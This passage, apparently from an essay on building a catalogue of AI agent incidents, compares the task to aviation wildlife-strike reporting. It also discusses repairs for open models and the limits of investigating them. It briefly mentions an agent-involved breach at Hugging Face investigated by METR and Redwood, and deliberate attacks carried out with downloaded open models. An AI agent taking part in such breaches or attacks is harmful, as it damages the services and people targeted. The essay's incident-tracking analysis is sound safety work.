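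Several reports of the same event are also useful, even if they take an editor some time to handle. American aviation collects reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife through one main system and at least ten others. Staff of the national air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%, which other people had already filed.

Repairs are the hardest part to carry over to AI agents. A publisher can release a safer version of an open model but can't withdraw the old one, so lasting fixes have to be made in the systems that agents act on, such as payment services and websites. Lessons about those fixes have to reach people outside any industry group. Accascina argues in CircleID that if members of an information-sharing exchange keep what they learn to themselves, developers elsewhere will repeat the same mistakes, and the members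 will eventually suffer too.

Open models are easier to investigate in one respect, because anyone can download the exact weights and rerun an incident hundreds of times, whereas METR and Redwood's investigators could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. But rerunning an incident requires knowing which model was involved and whether somebody had altered it. GovAI wants rules that make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, but a criminal with a downloaded model would ignore them. For deliberate attacks with open models, a catalogue will have to depend on victims' logs and on outsiders who watch for attack traffic.
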